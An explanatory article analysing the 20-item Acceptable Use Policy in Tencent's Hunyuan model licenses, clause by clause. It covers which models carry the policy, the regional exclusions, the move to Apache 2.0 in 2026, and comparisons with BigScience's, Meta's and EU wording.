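# The Acceptable Use Policy in Tencent's Hunyuan Model Licenses

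## What the policy is and which models carry it

The Acceptable Use Policy in Tencent's Hunyuan licenses is a list of 20 uses that Tencent, a Chinese technology conglomerate, prohibits for anyone who downloads some of its AI models. Hunyuan, which Tencent now calls Hy, is the company's family of models for text, images, video and 3D objects. The list is Exhibit A of the license and is dated November 5, 2024. The prohibited uses include malware, election disinformation and anything military. In 2026, however, Tencent released its main language model under a license with no such list, so whether the policy applies depends on which model a person downloaded and sometimes on when they downloaded it.

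### Why a downloadable model comes with rules

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet. It can then log requests, block some of them and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own machine. The developer does not see what the copy produces and cannot switch it off. Users can also retrain their copy to remove refusals the developer built in.

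The developer still has the legal right to set terms. A license grants permission to use a work and states the conditions. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, allows any use. Tencent and Meta have each written their own "community license" instead, which lets the public use a model for free under conditions. One of those conditions is an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The policy relies on the user's promise instead of a technical control, and how far a court would enforce that promise is a separate question.

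Under Tencent's (2025) license for Hunyuan3D 2.0, a generator of 3D objects, a user accepts the terms by clicking to agree or by using any part of the model. Section 2 grants rights only to people who follow the policy, and section 5 makes the policy part of the contract. Section 5 also requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions in their agreement with the next user (a flow-down clause). If a user breaks the terms, Tencent may end the license, and the user must then delete the model.

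The policy applies to the original files and to "Model Derivatives", which include modified copies and any other model trained to imitate Hunyuan, for instance on text or images that Hunyuan produced. A single output is not a derivative, and Tencent claims no rights in outputs. Section 5(b), a separate rule outside the list of 20, prohibits using the model or its outputs to improve any AI model outside the Hunyuan family. That rule has drawn at least as much anger as anything in the policy.

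### The releases of 2024 and 2025

Tencent was using its own license before the policy's date. It released its image generator HunyuanDiT in May 2024, and the file listing for Tencent's *HunyuanDiT* from that summer shows a license labeled "tencent-hunyuan-community". That file cannot have contained the version of the policy last modified in November, but it may have contained an earlier one. The words "Last modified" may mean there was one, and the file was 14.6 kilobytes, nearly as long as the 15.3-kilobyte license that Tencent attached to its language model Hunyuan-Large that autumn. File sizes are weak evidence, though, and it is still unclear whether HunyuanDiT's first users accepted a list of forbidden uses.

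Hunyuan-Large is the most likely origin of the current list. ApX's *Hunyuan Large*, an entry in an online catalogue of model specifications, gives the model's release date as November 5, 2024 and its license as the Tencent Hunyuan Community License. The policy has the same date, which suggests that Tencent finished the list for this release.

Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2024) put the first Hunyuan3D model, from the same month, under a "Non-Commercial License Agreement" instead. Much of that license repeats the community license, but its section 4 sets "non-commercial terms" where the community version limits the size of the licensee. These license files can also change after release. Huiwenshi's *Update LICENSE.txt* added a clause to the Hunyuan3D-1 license requiring anyone who builds a service on the model to tell end users who really provides the service and to state that Tencent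 does not endorse it. The same clause appears in the 2025 community licenses.

The evidence is clearer from December 2024 onward. Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2024) for the video generator HunyuanVideo placed that model under the community license. Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025) for a later model, Hunyuan Custom, reproduced the full HunyuanVideo license, including all 20 prohibitions. The later 3D and image models have their own license texts. The table lists four of these licenses and the two models that Tencent moved to Apache 2.0 in 2026.

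| Model | Date | License | Excluded regions | User threshold | Date on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | December 3, 2024 | Community | EU, UK, South Korea | 100 million | November 5, 2024 |
| Hunyuan3D 2.0 | January 21, 2025 | Community | EU, UK, South Korea | 1 million | November 5, 2024 |
| Hunyuan3D 2.1 | June 13, 2025 | Community | EU, UK, South Korea | 1 million | November 5, 2024 |
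| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 28, 2025 | Community | EU, UK, South Korea | 100 million | November 5, 2024 |
| Hy-MT2 | Relicensed May 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None | None | No policy |
| Hy3 | July 6, 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None | None | No policy |

The unchanged date is accurate, since the 20 items in the four community licenses match word for word apart from the model's name, including a stray dash in the item on machine-generated content. Tencent has revised the text around them. The HunyuanVideo license defines "Tencent" as THL A29 Limited, a subsidiary that no longer exists. The current Hunyuan3D 2.0 license says older copies should be read as naming whichever Tencent companies own the rights.

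Tencent seems to write its licenses from a template. The definition of the licensed model in Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 license (2025) still names "Tencent Hunyuan Image 2.1", followed by the web addresses of version 3.0. Using a template helps explain why the license for a 3D shape generator bans unlicensed legal and medical practice, which makes more sense for a chatbot.

Several other 2025 releases came under the same license. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry lists it for Hunyuan-7B, a language model released in July. Tencent's notice for HunyuanImage 2.1 (2025) applies it to that image model, and a user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face quoted eight of the policy's items from the license. For HunyuanVideo-1.5, a video generator released in November, the European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* (2026) entry lists the community license and adds that the Open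 Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has not approved the license.

### Who is too large to use the models freely

Section 4 of each community license gives large companies no rights until Tencent grants them, which it may do or refuse "in its sole discretion". A company counts as large if the monthly active users of all its products, including those unrelated to AI, exceed a threshold.

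The 100-million-user threshold for HunyuanVideo and HunyuanImage 3.0 affects only the largest internet companies, but the 1-million-user threshold for the 3D models covers many ordinary game studios and shopping sites. Such a company has to email Tencent its name, line of business and intended use. Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.1 license (2025) also requires the company's plans to modify the model. Tencent does not explain the hundredfold difference. One possible reason, inferred from the timing, is commercial. Tencent (2025) launched its own Hunyuan 3D creation engine worldwide that November, and a low threshold steers mid-sized companies into talks with Tencent before they build on the free version.

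The user count applies only to the month before the model's release. On a plain reading, a start-up that was below the threshold then and later grows past it does not lose its license. Critics have often missed this, including in the dispute over Hy-MT2.

### The excluded regions

All four community licenses in the table open with a notice in capitals that they do not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The licenses define the rest of the world as the "Territory". Use outside the Territory is also the first of the policy's 20 prohibitions, which also cover writing ransomware with the model.

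The exclusion also covers the models' outputs, which section 5(c) forbids anyone to use, distribute or display outside the Territory. Read literally, this means a filmmaker in Brazil who makes a clip with HunyuanVideo may not show it in Germany.

People in the excluded countries found this hard to interpret. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on the forum of the image and video tool ComfyUI, Arunderan noted that the program now offered HunyuanVideo by default. Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use the model at all, publish the results on YouTube or sell them, and mentioned a rumor that a well-known video maker had taken down a clip over the license. The rumor may be false, but it shows how the exclusion can deter people even if Tencent does nothing.

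Tencent gives no reason for the exclusion in the licenses, so any explanation is an inference. The obvious one is regulation. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and South Korea passed a broad AI law that December. But the UK had no general AI statute when Tencent wrote these licenses. All three places have strict data-protection laws, so concern about personal data in the training material would explain the list better than AI law alone.

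Tencent's later decisions suggest that the law had left it a choice about regional limits. None of these laws had been repealed by July 2026, when Tencent released Hy3 with no such limits. Tencent has since named Cafe24, a South Korean e-commerce company, as one of the partners through which it offers the model. Either Tencent now sees less legal risk than it did before, or it considers a language model less risky than models that generate pictures and video.

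### The move to Apache 2.0

In a 2025 thread on HunyuanImage 2.1's Hugging Face page, *License...?*, a user named CyborgPaloma called the license "predatory" and told others to avoid the model. CyborgPaloma objected to the ban on improving other models, the excluded regions and several of the prohibitions, which the user thought vague enough to cover almost anything. Another user, Wenaka, replied that this was too extreme and that the license worked more as a disclaimer, protecting the vendor from blame for what users generate. CyborgPaloma answered that ordinary open-source licenses already disclaim liability without listing forbidden uses. That is correct, but a disclaimer protects only the developer, while a use policy at least aims to protect other people. CyborgPaloma, who uses AI as a disability aid, was most disappointed that Tencent had restricted its translation model.

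The change also came with a translation model, Hy-MT2, which Tencent first released under a "Tencent HY Community License". A long complaint on Hugging Face, titled *You open-sourced my ass*, concluded that this license did not meet the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software. Its main charge was that Tencent could take the model away from anyone who became successful. The complaint quoted the user threshold with an ellipsis just after the word "If", where the earlier Hunyuan licenses have the words that tie the user count to the release date. If Tencent kept those words for Hy-MT2, as the otherwise matching text suggests, the charge was wrong.

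Other parts of the complaint were sounder. The ban on improving other models does restrict what people can do with their copy, and the license does require every dispute to go to the courts of Hong Kong. None of the complaint's five points concerned the list of prohibited uses.

According to a May 2026 reply in the thread, Hy-MT2 was now under Apache 2.0, with "maximum freedom for research, commercial use, fine-tuning, and derivatives". The complainant thanked Tencent for listening and said the issue was closed.

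Hy3, a larger language model with 295 billion parameters, also changed licenses. Tencent's *Hy3-preview* model card shows that the preview of April 23, 2026 came under the Tencent Hy Community License. On July 6 Tencent (2026) released the finished model under Apache 2.0, which it described as "commercially friendly". On the discussion page for Tencent's *Hy3*, a user in the EU, ilintar, thanked the company for "listening to the feedback and removing the EU license blocks". When another user asked what the old terms had been, ilintar pointed to the license of an earlier translation model, HY-MT1.5-7B, which prohibited all use in the EU.

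These users believed that their complaints had worked, and for Hy-MT2 the order of events supports them. In its account of Hy3, Tencent does not mention complaints. It presents the license, along with releases on several third-party platforms, as a way to get more developers to use the model. Tencent could have had both motives. In either case, it dropped the list of prohibited uses because Apache 2.0 does not accommodate one, and there is no sign that it had reconsidered the prohibitions themselves.

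### What still carries the policy in late 2026

The Apache 2.0 announcements cover Hy-MT2 and Hy3 and do not change the licenses of Tencent's image, video and 3D models. The license file for Hunyuan3D 2.0 still contained all 20 prohibitions in August 2026, and nothing indicates that Tencent has relicensed Hunyuan3D 2.1, HunyuanImage 3.0 or HunyuanVideo-1.5. Releasing a successor under a freer license also does not change the license of older language models such as Hunyuan-7B.

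It is harder to tell which license covers HY-World 2.0, a model that builds 3D scenes from text or pictures. Tencent released it in stages between April 16 and May 18, 2026, while the company's licensing was changing. The model card for Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026) describes it as "open-source", but this doesn't settle the terms, because Tencent also wrote "We open-source Hy3 preview" about a model under the community license. Users would need to check the license file that comes with each of HY-World 2.0's component models.

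The Hy3 preview, which was available by April 2026, was still under the community license in August, a month after the finished model came out. The two models are the same size and have nearly the same name, but only the preview's users have to accept Tencent's restrictions.

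## The twenty prohibitions, clause by clause

Exhibit A opens with the words "You agree not to use Tencent Hunyuan or Model Derivatives", and each of the 20 items completes that sentence. Some items apply only when the user intends harm, others apply regardless of intent, and a few rule out an entire field of work.

The opening words cover only use of the model. A single output is not a Model Derivative, so someone who merely receives a Hunyuan picture or 3D file is not using the model, and has usually never accepted the license either. The person who made the file, however, is bound by section 2 of Tencent's license, under which a licensee must not "encourage or permit anyone else to violate" the policy. Handing over a file for a forbidden use may therefore be a breach, although it is odd to say that someone violated a policy they never agreed to.

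### Place and law (items 1 and 2)

Location alone triggers item 1. Any use outside the Territory breaks it, however harmless.

Item 2 bans use that violates "any applicable" law or regulation, even unknowingly. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 AI developers and found a clause like this in all of them. Such clauses cover dangers that a list does not name and stay current as the law changes. The drawback is that what they prohibit depends on where the user is. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek, two other Chinese developers, forbid content that subverts state power or damages the honor of the state. Tencent's list has no such item, but for a user in mainland China, item 2 makes the country's content laws part of the contract.

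Item 2 also applies no matter how minor the offense is. For example, a café that makes a poster with HunyuanImage 3.0 and hangs it in breach of a local sign ordinance has technically broken the model's license.

### Harm to people, minors and computer systems (items 3, 4, 6, 10 and 16)

Item 3 bans using the model "To harm Yourself or others", and item 4 bans repurposing or distributing its output for the same purpose. The natural reading is that the user must aim to cause harm. On that reading, a company whose chatbot mistakenly gives someone dangerous diet advice would not violate either item. But it is at least arguable that a harmful result is enough, because Tencent included the word "intentionally" in items 9 and 18 and left it out here.

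CyborgPaloma, a Hugging Face user who criticized the HunyuanImage 2.1 license in September 2025, called item 3 vague and asked how anyone could obey item 4 without knowing which pictures online came from Hunyuan. The second problem is limited because, on the natural reading, sharing a picture of unknown origin breaks item 4 only if the person shares it to hurt someone.

Item 6 protects minors, makes the purpose test explicit, and covers attempts. Item 10 bans malware "or any other content to be used for the purpose of harming electronic systems". It is unclear whether the purpose test applies to malware too or only to the "other content". If it doesn't apply to malware, a security researcher who writes a virus to test a detector is in breach. Item 16 covers terrorism and violent extremism with verbs ranging from "perform" to "encourage". Most describe deliberate acts, but a person can "facilitate"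 something without meaning to.

### Bypassing safeguards (item 5)

Item 5 forbids users to "override or circumvent" the safeguards that Tencent has put in place, whatever their purpose. It would cover anyone who retrains Hunyuan-7B, a language model, to stop refusing dangerous requests, including a safety researcher measuring how easily the refusals can be removed. The lack of a research exemption is common in the industry. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers in which none exempted researchers comprehensively.

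Ordinary retraining is a harder case, because a company that retrains Hunyuan-7B on its customer emails could weaken the refusals without noticing. The company probably doesn't violate item 5, since "to override" suggests a deliberate act. Item 5 covers only Tencent's own filters, not those a hosting company adds.

### Deception (items 7, 8, 12 and 13)

Item 7 has two conditions: the content must be "verifiably false", and the user must intend to harm others or influence an election. A faked photograph of a candidate taking a bribe meets both. A misleading video made entirely of true statements does not, and neither does an honest campaign poster. Klyman contrasts developers that ban all misinformation with those that ban only verifiable falsehoods meant to cause harm. Tencent takes the second, looser approach, except that it also bans falsehoods meant to influence an election, even if the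 user intends no harm.

Item 8 bans "false online engagement", such as fake reviews, whatever the motive. CyborgPaloma wondered whether this included chatbots. It probably doesn't if the operator presents the bot as a bot, since engagement is false when someone pretends that a real customer or follower is behind it.

Item 13 bans impersonating "another individual" without consent, authorization or legal right. It requires no intent to deceive, so an obvious comic impression might count unless the law gives the user a right to parody. It covers only the impersonation of individuals, so a forged letter from a bank falls under item 2 and the law on fraud instead.

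Ordinary users are most likely to break item 12. Anyone who places generated text, images or code in "any public context" without "expressly and conspicuously" identifying it as machine-generated violates the item, even if they do nothing else wrong.

Suppose a furniture shop uses HunyuanImage 3.0 to make a picture of a lamp in a sunny room and prints it on a billboard without a label. The shop has broken item 12, even if nobody was misled and local advertising law requires no label. An invisible watermark would not satisfy the item, because it is not conspicuous. CyborgPaloma fairly complained that Tencent gives no instructions for labeling. The shop cannot tell from the license how large the label must be, or whether it needs one if a designer used the model only to generate the sunlight.

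The answer may change if an advertising agency makes the picture and the shop puts it up. Item 12 applies to someone who generates or disseminates content "and" places it in public. The agency places nothing in public, and the shop may never have accepted the license. Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms*, updated in June 2026, do not have this gap. They cover AI features sold through the company's cloud business and require a visible label on output shared "publicly or to a third party".

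### Harassment and personal data (items 9 and 11)

Both items depend on intent. Item 9 bans using the model to "intentionally defame, disparage or otherwise harass" people. The phrase "otherwise harass" suggests that Tencent meant only disparagement that amounts to harassment, although "disparage" alone would also cover a rude restaurant review.

Item 11 bans generating or spreading personal information "with the purpose of harming others". It does not apply to a data broker who uses Hunyuan-7B to collect names and addresses from web pages and sells them to advertisers, because the broker's purpose is to make money. Tencent Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a separate document, is stricter. It bans cloud customers from sharing another person's identifiable information without "express consent", whatever their purpose.

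### Automated decisions, discrimination and vulnerable groups (items 14, 17 and 18)

Item 14 bans "high-stakes automated decisions" in fields that affect a person's "safety, rights or wellbeing". The examples include law enforcement, migration, health, credit, housing and insurance. The ban applies regardless of intent, and Tencent defines no exceptions, even for a system that a regulator has approved.

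A hospital in São Paulo might use Hunyuan-7B to read the notes on arriving patients and rank them by urgency. If the ranking takes effect on its own, the hospital breaks item 14, even if the software ranks patients better than the staff do. If a nurse reads the ranking and then sets the order, the nurse has made the decision and the item probably does not apply. It is harder to tell whether the item applies if the nurse has ten seconds per patient and accepts nearly every suggestion. Tencent does not define "automated", so the license doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough.

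CyborgPaloma read item 14 too broadly, as banning the model from any workflow that involves risk. The item covers decision-making, and translating a patient's notes is not making a decision.

The missing qualification appears in Tencent Cloud's use policy, which bans automated decisions in regulated sectors only when they lack "appropriate human oversight and compliance safeguards". Tencent Cloud's AI terms are stricter on medical diagnosis and law-enforcement decisions, which they ban even when a human is in charge. The São Paulo hospital could therefore comply with Exhibit A by putting a nurse in control, but still be barred from running the same system on Tencent Cloud if its triage counts as diagnosis.

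Item 17 covers uses "intended to discriminate against or harm" people. A bank whose software unintentionally rejects women more often does not break it, though it would break item 14 if no human made the lending decisions. Besides protected characteristics, the forbidden grounds include "online or offline social behavior" and predicted personality. Read literally, the item covers a shop that withholds discounts from customers who return too many goods, because the shop is discriminating on the basis of social behavior. Tencent presumably meant only unjust discrimination but did not write that.

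Item 18 is the hardest to violate. A user violates it only by intentionally exploiting the vulnerabilities of a specific group in order to "materially distort" someone's behavior, in a way that causes or is likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". Financial loss does not count, so a sales bot that pressures confused elderly customers would violate item 18 only if it was also likely to distress them.

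### Offense to other countries' morals (item 15)

Item 15 bans any use that "violates or disrespects" the ethics or morals of another country or region, even if the user did not intend to offend.

Suppose a comedian in Chicago uses HunyuanVideo to make a sketch of a foreign king dancing in pajamas. The sketch is lawful in the United States, but many people in the king's country consider mocking the monarch shameful. Read literally, item 15 prohibits the sketch, even if nobody in that country ever sees it. Item 2 probably does not apply while the video stays out of the country, since that country's laws would not be "applicable". Item 13 might apply if the king looks lifelike, but the comedian could then rely on a legal right to parody, a defense that item 15 does not offer.

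CyborgPaloma asked whether anyone keeps a list of these standards, given that neighbors can't agree on them, and whether Tencent meant laws. If Tencent meant laws, item 15 would add nothing to item 2, so item 15 must cover some lawful content. Nobody could comply with the literal text, because a film that celebrates a same-sex wedding offends moral standards in some countries and a film that ridicules one offends them in others. A more workable reading would limit the item to content that a user aims at a particular country, but nothing in the license supports that limit.

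### Military purposes (item 19)

Item 19 reads, in full, "For military purposes". It applies to any use in that field, regardless of intent, and Tencent defines no exception for defense, medicine, disaster relief or training. Even routine uses, such as an army cook asking Hunyuan-7B for a soup recipe, are arguably prohibited.

Other developers have taken different positions on military use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the restrictions in DeepSeek's license. Klyman notes that OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

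Barrera, Haste and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI-Powered 3D-Content Creation for Military Training*, turned pictures from US Marine Corps course materials into 3D models for virtual lessons in maintenance and safety. They adapted Zero-1-to-3, a model unrelated to Hunyuan, and designed the system to run on a school's own server because much of the teaching material is classified. Using Hunyuan3D 2.0 instead would have broken item 19, even though the aim was to teach technicians to maintain equipment such as engines and radios.

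Item 19 probably does not apply if an artist makes a truck with Hunyuan3D 2.0 for a civilian game and sells the file in an online store, and a defense contractor later buys it for a combat simulator. The artist had no military purpose. The contractor never used the model, and the truck is an output, which Tencent's license does not count as a Model Derivative. Item 4 covers the reuse of outputs, but only reuse to cause harm. Item 19 would apply if the contractor had commissioned the truck and told the artist what it was for.

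Outputs can also help build other military software. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) used FLUX, another developer's image generator, to make training pictures for software that recognizes 15 classes of military vehicle. Doing this with HunyuanImage 3.0 would break item 19 and section 5(b), the rule against improving other AI models. But the finished software would not imitate Hunyuan, so it would not be a Model Derivative, and item 19 would not cover its later use in the field.

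### Unlicensed professional practice (item 20)

Item 20 bans the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" and gives finance, law and medicine as examples. The ban depends on whether the user has the right to practice, regardless of the user's intentions or the quality of the advice.

Item 20 is narrower than CyborgPaloma's summary of it, "everything ever". A licensed doctor can use the model at work without breaking item 20, and asking it about one's own rash is not practicing medicine. A start-up that sells legal advice from Hunyuan-7B with no lawyer involved probably does break item 20, but in many places it would be breaking the law anyway, so the item largely repeats item 2. Item 20 is least clear for unregulated occupations, such as life coaching, where it is hard to know whose authorization would count.

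Tencent Cloud's AI terms are stricter still, forbidding customers to generate medical, legal or financial advice and then pass it on or rely on it, with no exception for licensed professionals. Tencent Cloud's general use policy allows such advice if the customer discloses the use of AI and requires independent professional review, but the AI terms prevail where the two conflict.

### Surveillance, weapons and other uses the list does not name

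The list never uses the word "surveillance". In 2024, Klyman found that only seven of 30 developers' policies covered the subject, including Google's, which banned "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". Under Exhibit A, a surveillance project is a breach only if it falls under one of the listed prohibitions. This matters most for language models such as Hunyuan-7B, which can summarize intercepted messages or compile profiles.

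| Use of Hunyuan-7B | Breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police read private messages without the warrant that local law requires | Yes | Item 2: the use is illegal |
| A stalker compiles a woman's address and routine in order to threaten her | Yes | Item 11: the purpose is harm |
| A city scores residents and cuts off their benefits with no official involved | Yes | Item 14: the decision is automated |
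| An agency profiles an ethnic minority in order to deny its members jobs | Yes | Item 17: the discrimination is intended |
| A betting company looks for signs of addiction and urges those players to bet more | Probably | Item 18: psychological harm is likely |
| Police lawfully track who attends protests, and officers decide whom to question | Probably not | The use is lawful and humans decide |
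| An employer lawfully monitors staff chats, and a manager decides whom to dismiss | Probably not | The use is lawful and a human decides |

The last two rows show a gap in the policy's coverage of police who track protesters. Items 2 and 14 do not apply where the law permits the tracking and a person makes the decisions. Items 11, 17 and 18 depend on the user's intent. Attending a protest is "offline social behavior", so item 17 would cover police who set out to punish protesters, but police will normally describe their purpose as public order. An army that did the same tracking would break item 19.

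The image generators could contribute indirectly by producing images of faces to train a recognition system. Section 5(b) forbids that, but it isn't specific to faces and would also forbid using generated images to train a system that recognizes birds.

The list also doesn't mention weapons, including biological, chemical and nuclear ones. Seven of the 30 policies in Klyman's study named weapons. The general items still cover the worst cases. Someone who plans an attack with a pathogen breaks items 3 and 16 and almost certainly item 2, and a military weapons laboratory breaks item 19. But the general items don't cover dangerous activity that is lawful and has no harmful aim. Klyman mentions public libraries whose rules for 3D printers forbid untraceable homemade guns. Tencent's 3D licenses have no such rule. Where it is legal to make a gun at home, a hobbyist who designs one with Hunyuan3D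 2.0 without meaning harm breaks none of the 20 items.

Exhibit A mentions critical infrastructure only as a field in which it forbids automated decisions. By contrast, Tencent Cloud's March 2026 terms for its online 3D service ban using the service to operate nuclear plants, air traffic control or life support where a failure could kill or injure someone.

For image and video models, the omission of sexual content may matter more. Exhibit A does not ban pornography, while Tencent Cloud bans it outright, along with "non-consensual intimate imagery". A fake nude of a real adult breaches Exhibit A if the user makes it to harass the person, it counts as impersonation, or local law forbids it. Someone who makes such a picture for private use where no law forbids it may not have broken the policy.

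### Are the vague items only a shield for Tencent?

CyborgPaloma feared that the vague wording would let Tencent decide after the fact that almost any use broke the terms. Wenaka replied that the license mainly protects the vendor. Klyman similarly describes use policies in general as a way to move responsibility and liability from the developer to the user.

But Tencent did not need 20 prohibitions for that. Section 6 already protects the company by making users "solely responsible" for outputs and requiring them to defend it against third-party claims, and section 7 disclaims nearly all liability. The list in Exhibit A adds grounds for ending the license. Any breach is enough, so the furniture shop with the unlabeled billboard faces the same sanction as someone who writes ransomware.

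That supports CyborgPaloma's complaint about items like 15, which a user can break without knowing it. But the claim that Tencent could penalize practically every use is exaggerated, because items 6, 7, 9, 11, 17 and 18 require a bad purpose or intent that most users don't have.

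## Where the wording comes from and how it differs from Meta's Llama policy

At least 12 of the 20 prohibitions match or resemble clauses that other developers had published before November 2024. Tencent credits no source, and similar wording alone doesn't establish which text its lawyers used. Comparing the texts shows where Tencent's list departs from the standard wording, and those departures account for several of the list's gaps.

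### The BigScience restrictions

Eight items resemble restrictions in Open RAIL-M (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote this license, which any developer could attach to a model. Its 13 restrictions follow the words "You agree not to use the Model or Derivatives of the Model", and Tencent's list opens the same way with different names. Tencent's item 6, on minors, matches BigScience's second restriction word for word, and items 2, 7, 9, 11, 12, 17 and 18 have close counterparts.

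These items match Open RAIL-M, from August 2022, more closely than the license BigScience wrote for BLOOM that May. Tencent's items 7 and 12 both contain the phrase "information and/or content", which BigScience introduced when it adapted the BLOOM license to other kinds of model.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) examined the licenses of about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that developers continued to adopt RAIL licenses on a large scale. Tencent could therefore have come across the wording in many places besides the original.

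The differences matter more than the similarities:

| Tencent's item | BigScience in 2022 | Tencent in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, false information | "with the purpose of harming others" | Adds "or influencing elections" |
| 9, harassment | No mention of intent | Adds "intentionally" |
| 11, personal data | Data "that can be used to harm an individual" | Data spread "with the purpose of harming others" |
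| 12, AI labels | "in any context" | "in any public context" |
| 17, discrimination | Covers intended and unintended discrimination | Covers only intended discrimination |

Three of these changes narrow a prohibition by requiring a bad intention. A data broker who sells names and addresses to advertisers would not break Tencent's item 11 but could well break BigScience's version, because a stalker can use an address to harm someone. A bank whose software rejects women without the bank intending it would break BigScience's rule on discrimination but not Tencent's item 17. Either Tencent narrowed these clauses itself or it worked from a text that someone else had already narrowed.

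Tencent's list also lacks two of BigScience's restrictions. One forbids medical advice, and the other forbids generating information for use in law enforcement, the courts, immigration or asylum, for example to predict who will commit a crime. The second restriction would have covered police who lawfully track protesters, a use that Exhibit A probably permits.

### Clauses that match Meta's and Databricks's

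Three more items, on fake reviews (item 8), impersonation (item 13) and unlicensed professions (item 20), match clauses in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) almost exactly. The only difference in the list of professions is that Meta ends with "related professional practices" and Tencent with "other professional practices". Llama 4 came out after Tencent's policy, but Meta had used these clauses since Llama 2 in 2023. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* also opens with a commitment to "promoting safe and fair use of its tools and features", and Tencent "endeavors to promote" the same thing.

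Item 12 is closest to a clause from Databricks, an American data company that released the language model DBRX in March 2024. Halfacree's *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM* quotes the company's ban on placing generated information "in any public context" without a disclaimer. The word "public" appears in Databricks's and Tencent's clauses but not in BigScience's. Databricks and BigScience require an "intelligible" disclaimer, while Tencent goes further by requiring a conspicuous one.

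The license containing the policy also resembles other model licenses. The sentence that makes the policy part of the contract matches one in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, including a parenthesis about trade compliance laws. The rule against improving other AI models resembles one from Databricks (2024), whose license also has a user threshold tied to the release date, although it is set at 700 million users. The definition of "Model Derivatives" goes back to BigScience, but it is closer to the one in the terms Google published for its Gemma models in February 2024, which also use the name "Model Derivatives".

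Tencent's November 2024 license contained a restriction on improving other models that Meta had dropped in July with Llama 3.1. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Llama 2 and Llama 3 came with such a ban, but since Llama 3.1 anyone may train another model on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Item 15, on the morals of other countries, has no counterpart in BigScience's or Meta's list. It may be closest to China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, which require providers and users to respect social morality and ethics. Tencent's item extends a similar demand to "other countries or regions", which makes it impossible to follow literally.

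### The EU AI Act and its first draft

Items 17 and 18 resemble Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists the practices the Act bans outright. They are closer to the draft the European Commission proposed in April 2021 than to the law that passed in 2024. The draft banned exploiting the vulnerabilities of "a specific group of persons" in order to "materially distort" someone's behavior in a way likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". BigScience's 2022 list and Tencent's item 18 both have nearly the same sentence.

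Legislators later rewrote the provision. The final Article 5 also protects single individuals, applies even where distortion is a system's effect but not its aim, and covers "significant harm", which can be financial. Financial loss alone could therefore put the sales bot that pressures confused elderly customers in violation of the final Act, but not of Tencent's item 18. Item 17's phrase "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics" likewise matches the draft's ban on social scoring, whereas the final text has "known, inferred or predicted".

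Item 14 overlaps with Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk fields. Both include law enforcement, migration, critical infrastructure, credit, employment, education and insurance. Annex III also covers biometrics, courts and elections, which Tencent leaves out. The Act allows high-risk systems that meet requirements such as human oversight, whereas item 14 forbids the automated decisions it covers altogether.

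Item 14 matches the usage policies OpenAI published in January 2024 more closely than it matches the Act. Those policies restricted automated decisions in nearly the same fields, listed in nearly the same order. Tencent's license, which does not apply in Europe, thus contains a good deal of European regulatory language, probably borrowed indirectly.

### Tencent's list beside Llama 4's

Llama 4's policy is Meta's newest for the Llama family. It groups its prohibitions under five headings, while Tencent's policy is a flat list, and it names many more specific activities, such as human trafficking, spam and the promotion of eating disorders. Meta publishes its policy on a web page and refers to it in the license, while Tencent includes its list in the license file.

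| Subject | Tencent's Exhibit A | Llama 4 policy | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Not mentioned | Guns and illegal weapons, including development | Meta |
| Drugs | Not mentioned | Illegal drugs and controlled substances | Meta |
| Critical infrastructure | No automated decisions | No use in operating it | Meta |
| Espionage | Not mentioned | Prohibited | Meta |
| Personal data | No use to harm others | No use without a legal right to the data | Meta |
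| AI labels | Required in public | No claim that a human made the output | Tencent |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Prohibited | No general ban | Tencent |
| Known dangers | No duty to disclose | Duty to tell end users | Meta |
| Reporting violations | No channel | Dedicated email address | Meta |
| Regional limits | No use in the EU, UK or South Korea | No multimodal license for people and companies based in the EU | Tencent |

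Meta's weapons clause would apply to a hobbyist who designs a legal homemade gun, even though the hobbyist breaks none of Tencent's 20 items. Meta's drugs clause may be too broad. A hospital pharmacy that uses Llama 4 to track its morphine is using it in connection with a controlled substance. But the clause comes under a heading about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", and the pharmacy could argue that stocktaking is not one of them.

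Meta's example for critical infrastructure is an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the City of Burlington's grid. Meta says the company may not do so, regardless of any government certificates it holds, but could still use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid. Under Tencent's item 14, the company could use Hunyuan-7B for the grid as well, provided that an engineer made the decisions.

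The two companies also treat deception differently. The furniture shop that posts an unlabeled picture of a lamp breaks Tencent's item 12. It would not break Llama 4's policy, because Meta forbids only "representing" that output is human-generated, and the shop makes no claim about how the picture was made. Meta is stricter about misleading content. Its FAQ defines disinformation to include material presented so as to suggest a false conclusion, which would cover the misleading video made of true statements that item 7 misses. Under the FAQ, the material need only mislead in fact, whether or not anyone intended it to. This is hard to reconcile with the policy itself, which lists the ban on disinformation under the heading "Intentionally deceive or mislead others".

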